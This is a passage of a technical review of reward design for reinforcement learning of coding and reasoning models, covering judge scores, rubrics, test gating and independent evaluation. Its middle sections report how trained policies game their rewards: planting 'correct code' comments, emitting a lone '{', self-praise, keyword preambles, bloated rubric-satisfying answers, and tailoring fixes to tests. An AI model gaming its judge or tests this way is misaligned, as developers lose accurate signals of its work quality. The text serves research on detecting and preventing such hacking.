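Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme failure in *PAPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with a judge's score as the only reward and no separate check that answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps, and then the answers grew steadily longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's scores approached their maximum. The team attributes this to the judge giving some long, wrong answers good scores, which made their advantage positive, so the policy produced more of them.

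A reward can also give partial credit for the share of tests passed, but easy tests then tend to outweigh hard ones. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as easy if the model passed it in over 80% of its attempts. On 53% of programming problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. Using the share of tests passed as the only reward gave a score of 29.4% on Codeforces contest problems, compared with 31.6% for an ordinary pass/fail reward.

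The correction divides each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate. If nine tests are easy and one is hard, the nine together count about as much as the hard one. A second factor gives more weight to tests that the policy rarely passes. These weights raised the score to 37.6%, and adding an advantage for passing every test raised it to 40.4%. The model had up to four tries at each problem, with feedback after each. In the same setting, training that relied on a separate reward model for partial credit collapsed.

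### Requiring the tests to pass first

A simple way to stop quality scores from rewarding failures is to count them only after a pass. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, use this design to reward good reasoning before the model writes its code:

reward = format + test reward + (reasoning score, if the tests pass)

The format term is 1 if the answer has the required structure. The reasoning score ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from a learned model. To train it, the team had a larger model write improved and deliberately flawed versions of the same reasoning, and the scorer learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

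A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.4% on a set of programming benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training with rewards for format and passing tests, and 58.5% when the reward also included the reasoning score. Counting a quality score only when the code passes its tests can therefore improve correctness on new problems. Part of the benefit may come from groups where every attempt passes, since the reasoning scores still differ among those attempts.

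When a faulty test rejects a correct patch, this design cannot use the quality score to soften the penalty, as addition can. If every patch in a group fails, the reward provides no signal. That wastes useful information when the judge can recognise real progress, but it also prevents training on the scores of a judge that can't.

Multiplying the test reward by the quality score also gives failed attempts a reward of 0, but it takes away credit for correctness. A passing attempt with a quality score of 0 gets the same reward as a failed attempt. In the group of eight, the average product is 0.375, so D's advantage is only +0.025. If the average were slightly higher, training would discourage D.

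### PAPO's separate comparison of correct answers

PAPO, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, calculates two advantages and adds them. The first compares the test rewards of all attempts in the group. The second compares only the quality scores of the correct ones:

total advantage = test advantage + (quality − average quality of correct attempts) / their standard deviation

Failing attempts get only the first part. The four passing attempts in the group of eight have an average quality of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.26, so D's second advantage is −1.35. Adding its test advantage of +1 gives a total of −0.35.

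The team trained on maths problems, where a 20-billion-parameter judge with access to the correct solution gave right answers 0, 0.5 or 1 for their reasoning. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's best scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer checker alone | 46.3% |
| Checker multiplied by quality | 46.7% |
| Two advantages, with quality compared across all attempts | 49.6% |
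| PAPO, with quality compared among correct attempts only | 51.3% |

With the checker alone, the share of attempts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, as more groups became entirely correct or entirely wrong. With PAPO it stayed near 44%. Replacing the judge's scores with random ones gave worse results than the checker alone, so the gain did not come simply from having a signal in more groups.

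When every answer in a group is correct, PAPO and multiplication give identical advantages, because every test reward is 1 and both formulas standardise the same quality scores. Tan and colleagues also credit part of PAPO's lead over multiplication to such groups, but the difference in updates must come from groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. In those groups, multiplication compares the quality of correct answers on a scale set mostly by the gap between correct and incorrect answers, while PAPO scales quality separately.

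That separate scale can make PAPO penalize a correct patch almost as strongly as a wrong one. Suppose seven of eight attempts pass, six with a quality of 1 and one with 0.4. The failing attempt's advantage is −2.65, and the passing attempt with a quality of 0.4 gets −2.07. In the team's own training, the lowest advantage of a correct answer was about −1.49. Such penalties may do little harm when the policy has plenty of better solutions to learn from, but they give the judge a lot of influence over which correct solutions the policy learns to produce.

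*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) uses ranks instead of scores. A judge compares all the correct answers to a question about images and text and sorts them into tiers. The method turns the tiers into extra rewards that add up to zero. If every answer lands in the same tier, all the extra rewards are zero. Ranking avoids the need for a judge whose scores are comparable across tasks.

Neither method has yet been tested on coding agents. PAPO improved results at every model size on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but Tan and colleagues note that agents using tools over many steps may behave differently.

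### How GAGAR grades a group

Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi designed GAGAR for long coding tasks. The policy makes 16 attempts at each task, and the team keeps only groups of attempts that include both passes and failures. An agent inspects all the attempts in a group together, in a workspace with the project, the full trajectories, the patches and the test results. It starts from a summary of each attempt, reads the relevant parts, and can run its own checks. Any criticism has to cite a line in the patch, an event in the trajectory or the result of a check. The agent ranks only the passing attempts and uses the failed ones as context.

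If a passing attempt relied on a leaked or external solution, it gets zero reward and counts as a failure. The agent scores each remaining pass from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% | Working around the symptom |
| Precise implementation | 25% | Scattered special cases |
| Minimal changes | 20% | Unrelated refactoring |
| No unintended side effects | 15% | New risks in core code |
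| Consistency with the project | 10% | Ignoring existing functions or style |

Fixed rules then sort the attempts into three tiers. An attempt reaches the top tier if it scores at least 4 on every criterion and has no severe fault in how the agent worked and no unresolved regression. It goes to the bottom tier if the agent rewrote code without being asked or tailored the fix to the tests, or if the attempt got the lowest score for its approach or scored 2 or less on both minimal changes and side effects. The rest go in the middle tier.

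Weighted scores set the initial order within each tier, and the agent can change that order if it gives evidence. Each attempt then gets a discount factor. The best attempt in the top tier gets 1, and the others in that tier get 0.9. Middle-tier factors run from 0.85 down to 0.4 by rank, and everything in the bottom tier gets 0.2. Tied attempts share a factor. If the agent doesn't declare a tie, two middle-tier attempts of nearly equal quality could get 0.85 and 0.4.

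### Redistributing the credit

Multiplying each passing attempt's advantage by its factor would reduce the total credit for success. GAGAR therefore multiplies all the passing advantages by one further number, which restores the original total:

new advantage = old advantage × factor / average factor of the passing attempts

In an invented example, four of eight attempts pass, with factors of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Each passing attempt starts with +0.5, for a total of 2.

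| Attempt | Factor | After discount | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| **Total** | | **1.50** | **2.00** |

The four failures each keep an advantage of −0.5, so the group's advantages again sum to zero. Without rescaling, the positive advantages would total 1.5 and the negative ones −2, and training would push harder against the failures than towards the successes.

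Under this formula, every passing attempt keeps a positive advantage. In the earlier case with seven passes, a factor of 0.4 would give the weakest pass an advantage of about +0.05, compared with −2.07 under PAPO. However, GAGAR cannot use groups in which every attempt passes, because they have no credit to redistribute. PAPO can still use differences in quality within those groups.

In practice the team caps the rescaling factor at 1.5 and then subtracts the group average. If all four passing attempts were in the bottom tier, restoring the full total would require a factor of 5. With the cap, the passes end up with +0.325 and the failures with −0.325, instead of ±0.5, so the model learns less from a task on which every passing patch is poor.

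### GAGAR's results and stability

The main experiment trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which has 310 billion parameters, on coding tasks only. The next table shows results on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long software tasks (not the coding agent of the same name), after 28 training steps.

| Training | Tasks passed | Turns per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 50.2% | 132.3 | 191,900 |
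| Discounts without rescaling | 56.2% | 143.5 | 236,000 |
| GAGAR | 62.2% | 111.6 | 172,900 |

The 12-point lead over tests alone exaggerates GAGAR's benefit, because the tests-only run was already deteriorating. That run had reached 58.5% at step 20, and the team stopped it at step 28. GAGAR peaked at 63.4% at step 44, about 5 points above the tests-only result at step 20. On SWE-bench Pro, the tests-only run levelled off at about 59%, while GAGAR reached 62.5% at step 52. At step 28 on that benchmark, GAGAR used 6.5% fewer turns and 14.1% fewer tokens.

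Part of the gain may come from controlling length. With tests alone, attempts on DeepSWE grew so long that more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate fell at the same time. A simple penalty for long attempts might have prevented some of this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

Discounting without rescaling was unstable. Over 30 steps, the average length of training attempts rose from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens without rescaling, and from 46,500 to 69,900 with it. Entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are, rose from 0.36 to 0.91 without rescaling and reached 0.51 with it. The pass rate on DeepSWE without rescaling dropped from 56.5% to 48.8% in two steps before recovering.

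These results support restoring the total, but the imbalance between positive and negative advantages can't be the only cause of instability. The run with tests alone had balanced advantages but still deteriorated, and at step 28 it did worse than the run with unbalanced discounts. Dong and colleagues warn against blaming quality-based rewards in general. If developers apply the discounts to the rewards and then subtract the group average, the advantages still sum to zero. The paper doesn't report repeated runs of any version, so chance may explain some of the differences.

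Grading was slow at first. With Claude Opus 5 as the grader, each group took about 2,000 seconds, and grading could not start until all 16 attempts had finished. The team fine-tuned a version of its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, as a grader, which cut the time to about 600 seconds. The system also grades finished groups while the policy works on other tasks. If a grading is unusable, for example because it omits a passing attempt, training falls back on the test results.

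Xiaomi then used GAGAR in larger training runs that mixed coding with other tasks. On DeepSWE, Flash reached 67.9% and Pro 71.9%, compared with 74.0% for Claude Opus 5. Xiaomi reports no matching runs without GAGAR, so these scores show that the method works at that scale but not how much it contributed.

### Whether the code was better or only closer to the criteria

Claude Opus 5 ranked the quality of up to three attempts per method on each of 30 DeepSWE tasks, with the attempts in random order and their methods hidden. At step 28, GAGAR's attempts had an average quality score of 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for tests alone, and ranked first in 65.0% of the groups. Among attempts that passed, GAGAR's average win rate was 69.8%.

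The win rate is the most informative of these figures. The other two partly reflect correctness, because the groups included failed attempts and GAGAR had fewer of them by then.

Hiding the method's name prevents one kind of bias, but Opus judged the attempts by the same five criteria that GAGAR had used in training. The comparison therefore shows that the policy learned what the grader rewarded and that a different model can detect the change, but not that the criteria capture what maintainers want or are weighted correctly. For example, if both models overrate short patches, the policy could have learned to leave out useful code and still won. Opus is also not fully independent of the training, since it was the grader in the first version of the method. The paper doesn't explain whether the grader that replaced it was trained on Opus's gradings.

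The criteria resemble common reasons maintainers rejected patches in METR's study, such as verbose code and ignoring a project's standards, so some of the improvement is probably real. Reviews by maintainers who had never seen the criteria would be a better test.

### Spreading the reward over the lines of a patch

GAGAR decides how much credit each attempt gets, but every step and line in an attempt still gets the same advantage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, divide the reward within a patch. They first train a model to predict how well a patch will do, using records of whether patches applied cleanly, what share of the tests they passed and how large they were. A second model scores each block of changed lines. The share of the reward that block i gets is

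share of block i = exp(score of i / 0.5) / sum of the same quantity over all blocks

Suppose the first model scores a patch 0.8 and the second scores the patch's three blocks 1, 0.5 and 0. The blocks' shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, so their rewards are 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. These still add up to 0.8, just as GAGAR preserves the total across attempts. Unchanged lines and file headings get no reward.

The team trained the second model on labels for individual blocks. It labeled every block in a passing patch as good. In failing patches, it labeled blocks as bad if they appeared in the error trace, which lists the function calls that led to the failure. Clear traces supplied 62% of the labels for failing patches, and cruder rules supplied the rest. People agreed with 82% of the labels from traces and 64% of those from the cruder rules.

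The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and PPO:

| How training spread the reward | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | Defects4J (Java) |
|---|---|---|
| No line-level model | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Evenly over all tokens | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| By larger sections of the patch | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| By statement | 40.3% | 22.1% |
| By block of changed lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

The 2.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified held across three training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.6 points. Training also reached the simpler version's final level in about 200 steps instead of 300. The gain was larger where clear error traces were available (3.6 points) than where the labels came from cruder rules (1.1 points), which suggests better labels would help further.

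Li and colleagues designed this method to find the lines that make a patch work, not to improve its quality. Every block in a patch that passes the tests gets a positive label, including unnecessary edits to unrelated files. To discourage such edits, developers would need a reviewer or judge to label individual blocks, much as GAGAR requires its grader to cite the problematic lines.

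## How models learn to exploit judges and rubrics

Training reinforces the work that the judge scores highly, even by mistake, whatever formula divides the credit. If the policy can trigger the same mistake again, it can raise its reward without writing better code.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

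score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias comes from features that affect the score but not quality, such as a comment claiming that the code is correct. Noise is random variation between judgments. In these terms, reward hacking occurs when average bias rises during training while average quality stays level or falls.

Random errors in a judge's scores tend to cancel over many attempts because they don't depend on anything the policy can repeat. The policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias, such as a preference for patches that contain a particular comment. Suppose eight patches are equally good, four contain the comment, and the judge adds 0.2 to those four. Their advantages are +0.1 and the others' are −0.1, so every such update makes the comment more common. Adding the comment also stays easy as the policy improves, while real improvements get harder to find.

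In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured such biases on contest problems in five languages. They took one correct and one incorrect human solution to each problem, removed the comments, and edited the code without changing what it did. The table shows the share of Python programs that two judges accepted as correct, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Change | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect programs |
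|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

GPT-4o still distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones almost as well when the "correct code" comment is added (J falls from 0.48 to 0.43). But the comment makes an incorrect program 12 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and the policy loses nothing by adding it. Telling the judges to write test cases first did not remove the biases. These judges are old, and newer ones may resist such crude comments.

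An optimiser can find a judge's preferences without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote another model's instructions. The agent found that the judge of the model's written explanations favoured certain keywords, so it made the model begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The judge also generalised poorly, agreeing with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

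### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody can observe true quality separately from bias. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias to a judge:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5, if the answer has a chosen feature

The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a specific format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical tasks, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The team dated the start of hacking to the step when set thresholds had been passed by both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

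| Feature | Task | Onset (step) | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Self-praise | Medicine | 460 | 0.57 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Particular words | Medicine | 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessing | Medicine | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Training reinforces such a feature along with the good work, which probably explains why the policy found it sooner. However, there were only six runs, and the two slowest involve the same feature.

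The damage varied. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the added bias, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after hacking. In medicine, training without the bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Two of the three hacked models still scored slightly above 42.8, so a developer who compared them only with the starting model would have seen an improvement. The ordinary judge also has biases, so its score only approximates true quality.

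The team also built an agent to estimate from training logs when the hacking began. The agent compares early answers with late ones and has access to the prompts, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bias bonus. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, while those of general coding agents were off by 33 to 70. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge has many.

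### Predicting which weakness comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that developers can predict the first exploit before training. Their measure combines the policy's habits with the judge's errors:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose the policy writes one worthless pattern in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. With 256 answers per step, about 3.1 answers containing this pattern are rewarded. Suppose the policy also writes a second pattern in only 0.3% of its answers, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. About 0.7 answers per step are rewarded for that one. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

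The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with a judge as the only reward. The 14 patterns included a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Because the model almost never wrote these by itself, the team added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in six, and the highest frequency in two.

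A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether a policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning one model to check answers raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also raised the share of problems on which it accepted a lone "{" from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early answers to these problems, so an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where honest answers also earned rewards, an accepted exploit received only 0.7 to 0.8.

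*CATCH* (Lyu et al., 2026) studies coding directly, using environments with deliberate loopholes. It finds that when hacking begins depends on the model's initial tendency to use a loophole and on how hard the reward is to earn. Both results fit the maths experiments. They suggest that developers of coding agents should worry most about judge biases that favour what agents already do. Agents often end with a confident summary, so even a small preference for such summaries could matter more than a glaring weakness that no agent is likely to trigger.

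### Exploiting the rubric instead of the judge

A policy can also get a high score for poor work even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from judge error in medicine and science. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. The table shows the share that all three rejected.

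| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as if it were stated, or accepted a related but different claim. The first mistake can also happen with code, for example when one criterion requires a patch to handle both empty and missing input. Splitting such a criterion in two should help.

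A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

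Rubrics for patches often include such penalties, such as for unrelated edits, so the imbalance may be smaller in code. It could still arise if most criteria reward additional checks, tests and special-case handling. A policy could satisfy these criteria with a bloated patch, and a single criterion for small changes might not outweigh them.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at each step. It scores all attempts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

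On average, dropping criteria independently changes only the scale of the advantages, which GRPO then removes by dividing by the standard deviation. But it also adds noise, and more of it when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of one heavy criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. The paper suggests that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts that depend on one criterion, but does not establish that this is why the method works.

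They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers to separate benchmark questions. These are Claude's scores:

| Criteria removed | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

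Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% of the criteria removed. In medicine, removing 60% gave a slightly worse result than removing none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric can keep rewarding the same shortcut. Each setting had only one training run. Stopping training near the peak would have helped far more than dropout, but the training judge's scores do not show when the peak occurs. An independent grader can detect it, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign that needs no grader. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In each of their four main runs, this gap was smallest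 within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked.

The opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria that separate the current attempts, scored 27.0 in medicine, below the ordinary rubric's 28.2. Methods such as *DRACO*, which look for criteria on which attempts differ, may have a similar problem, although they work differently and grade agents' trajectories.

Dropout needs to be adapted for code. If the rubric for a crash fix loses the criterion that the crash must stop, a patch that doesn't stop it can win that round. A safer version would always keep the tests and any essential requirements and drop only quality criteria.

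### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair rubrics before using them to train the policy. A model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row pass without an accepted revision.

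The team measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, repair raised this from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best other method. The gains were smaller on the two coding sets, from 69.2% to 72.6% and from 69.0% to 71.7%. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers, the nine-set average reached only 71.7%.

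Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the 2,000 training requests came from WildChat, a collection of general chat conversations, so the result may not carry over to coding agents. The paper does not track hacking during training, so its evidence for less hacking is indirect, such as gains that remained when the evaluation controlled for length and formatting. In code, an attack could provide stronger evidence, because the system could run the faulty patch to confirm the defect instead of relying on another model's opinion. Reflection's task judges already do something similar when they write incomplete solutions to expose weak tests.

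### Updating the verifier as the policy improves

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can remain effective as a policy improves. Any verifier only approximates what users want, partly because users often cannot state a requirement until they see something that violates it. Training widens the gap between what the verifier rewards and what users want. Eventually the policy either exploits the verifier or scores so well that the reward no longer distinguishes its attempts. Developers must therefore keep improving the verifier alongside the policy.

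The second outcome, saturation, is hard to dispute for a fixed set of tasks with pass/fail tests, but harder tasks can restore the signal without a new kind of verifier.

The evidence on exploitation is mixed. Without monitoring, Qwen's coding agent increasingly passed tests through shortcuts late in training, and the team's regularly updated monitor largely stopped this. The team compared that monitor only with no monitor, so the result does not show that the updates were necessary. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, exploitation did not increase with the stronger judge, even though it stayed fixed. With the weak judge, exploitation rose by similar amounts for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the larger policies were not clearly better at it. One of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted almost none of the worthless patterns, and no policy exploited it. These results show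 that a good fixed verifier can resist exploitation for a whole training run. They do not refute claims about what happens as capability keeps growing, because all of these policies are much weaker than a frontier coding agent.

The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. This rules out a perfect general verifier, but updating the verifier does not remove the limit. The theorem also does not imply that a policy will find the verifier's remaining errors.

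Updating the verifier may delay exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy found another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. A developer who blocks one shortcut at a time may therefore have to do so almost continuously. Replacing a vulnerable judge with a more robust one might work better. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) lists several methods that change the rubrics or the evaluator during training. A direct test of Qwen's claim would start two runs with the same verifier, update it in only one, and have independent reviewers grade the code from both.

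### How far a test requirement limits the damage

If the reward counts a judge's score only when the tests pass, a lone "{" or a confident explanation of broken code earns nothing, provided the tests are sound. This also removes the judge's influence when every attempt fails, a case in which a single accepted exploit would otherwise get a large advantage.

The policy can still exploit the judge among attempts that pass the tests. When every attempt in a group passes, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small bonus for flattering comments into a full-sized update. As the policy improves, more groups pass completely, and a larger share of the training signal comes from the judge. GAGAR avoids this problem by leaving out groups where every attempt passes, and other methods could skip the division.

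A test requirement does not fully protect the pass rate either. Take the reward

reward = 0, if the tests fail

reward = 1 + w × judge's score, if they pass

and suppose the policy passes 80% of the time with an average judge's score of 0.5. A new habit raises that score to 0.8 without improving the code, but makes the tests fail more often. With w at 1, the average reward is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 before the change. The habit still pays if the pass rate stays above 1.2 / 1.8, or about 67%, so the policy could gain reward while losing up to 13 points of correctness. With w at 0.1, it could lose only about 2 points. Limiting the judge's weight therefore matters as much as requiring a pass.

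Developers can also leave less for the judge to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can check, and shows the judge only the evidence it needs for each remaining criterion. For a patch, a program could count changed files and check the syntax, while the judge assesses readability from code with the comments removed. A separate check could cover the comments.

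The protection is limited by what the tests can detect. An agent that copies a published fix passes them, and a judge that sees only the patch may then give it a high score for quality. For web pages, basic tests would have done little to stop the policy from writing longer code to raise its scores from Qwen's static judges, since a bloated page can still work.

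## Whether the resulting code is better by independent measures

A model trained on a quality score will usually improve on that score, whether or not its code gets better. Suppose training raises the average score a judge gives the model's code by 0.4, of which 0.1 is real improvement and 0.3 comes from features the judge overrates. A second grader without this bias would show a gain of 0.1, while one with two-thirds of the bias would show a gain of 0.3 and seem to confirm most of the original 0.4.

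An independent check should have different biases from the training reward, and using a different model or program may not be enough to ensure that. GAGAR's blinded comparison, for example, used the same criteria as its training reward. The safest checks measure consequences, such as whether an attack on the program succeeds or whether the next developer can extend the code.

### A review of 628 studies

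*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews methods for improving the quality of model-written code and then tests some of them under equal conditions. The review covers July 2021 to October 2026 and includes 628 studies. Each study applied a technique to a language model, evaluated code that the model wrote or edited, and reported at least one numerical measure of quality other than correctness. Searches of three databases produced 6,942 distinct records, and citations and other checks added more. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the records and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. An engineer who rechecked a sample agreed with 80% of the decisions made from full texts. Kadam could not obtain the full text of 687 of the 1,777 reports sought, so the review leaves out a good deal of published work.

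About 76% of the techniques improved the quality they targeted, but only 70 of the 628 studies, including 15 of the 124 that trained models, measured any quality other than the targeted one and correctness. A method that makes code safer may therefore make it harder to read without anyone noticing.

Kadam criticises REAL because Yao and colleagues measured security on one set of tasks and maintainability on another, never both on the same programs. Their results therefore do not show whether the safer database programs were also well typed, or whether one model can learn both qualities without a conflict. Running Mypy on the database programs too would have been an easy first check.

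### The same methods at equal cost

In the controlled tests, Kadam ran ten techniques on up to four models. The most important baseline is a form of best-of-K selection. The model writes several programs, a filter removes those that fail the public example tests, and a ranker picks the one with the lowest weighted count of analyser warnings. Any technique that calls the model four times should beat this baseline with four calls, not just a single answer.

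One technique resembles REAL. It trains with GRPO and rewards a program for passing the tests with no analyser warnings. Another returns the warnings to the model and asks for revisions, which it keeps only if the public tests pass and the warnings decrease. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google:

| Measure | Single answer | Best of 4 | Revision from warnings | Trained model, best of 4 |
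|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 12.9 |
| Programs with a security warning | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% | 27.7% |
| Judge's maintainability rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
| Secure and correct on CWEval | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.3% | 56.2% |
| Secure and correct on BaxBench | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| HumanEval+ problems solved | 96.1% | 94.0% | 86.1% | 88.3% |
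| New contest problems solved | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.5% | 28.1% |

Training and revision clearly beat selection in the first two rows, which depend on the analysers that guided the techniques. In the next three rows, which come from a judge, security tests and real attacks, the trained model does not beat best-of-4 selection by more than the margin of error, and revision gets a lower rating from the judge. The trained version of the smaller Gemma model got a slightly better rating than selection, 4.44 against 4.27. Human raters who did not know which technique had produced the code rated the trained models only 0.07 points above selection, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

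Analyser warnings are still a useful signal. Choosing among four answers by their warnings, after the test filter, raised the judge's rating by 0.74 points and the BaxBench result by 7 points. Training on the same kind of signal added little more. The trained model also used best-of-4 selection in this comparison, so the table does not show how much training improves a single answer.

The effect on correctness depends on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, the trained 31B model scored 7.7 percentage points lower than the original model did with single answers, while the smaller Gemma model scored 3.7 points higher, which is within the margin of error. Revising code in response to warnings lowered the scores of three of the four models by 5 to 10 points, even with its test requirement. On contest problems published after every model's training cutoff, no technique made a significant difference,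 although losses of less than about six points could have gone undetected. The HumanEval+ losses may reflect memorised solutions, or may arise because a model that starts at 96% has little room to improve.

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, scoring each on the main measure of the quality it targets. One technique beat best-of-K selection by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 produced code that triggered fewer warnings than code chosen by selection, but only six produced a larger share of programs that were both secure and working.

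These results cast serious doubt on rewards based on analyser warnings. They are less informative about rubric judges that inspect a whole patch, because the reinforcement learning experiment used no such judge and trained only two mid-sized models. Most of the tasks were also single functions, where maintainability matters less than in a large project. Kadam and colleagues at the same company did the human ratings, but without seeing the automated scores.

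### Themis, a reward model for several qualities

A learned reward model could cover more of what maintainers care about than an analyser's rules do. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to score code on five criteria, including readability and maintainability. Each model takes an instruction specifying which criterion to apply and returns a single number.

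Much of the training data comes from GitHub. The researchers looked for commits (recorded changes to a project) that altered one file for one clear purpose, such as making it easier to read, and treated the later version as the better one. With other sources, this gave over 350,000 pairs. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the right choice:

probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

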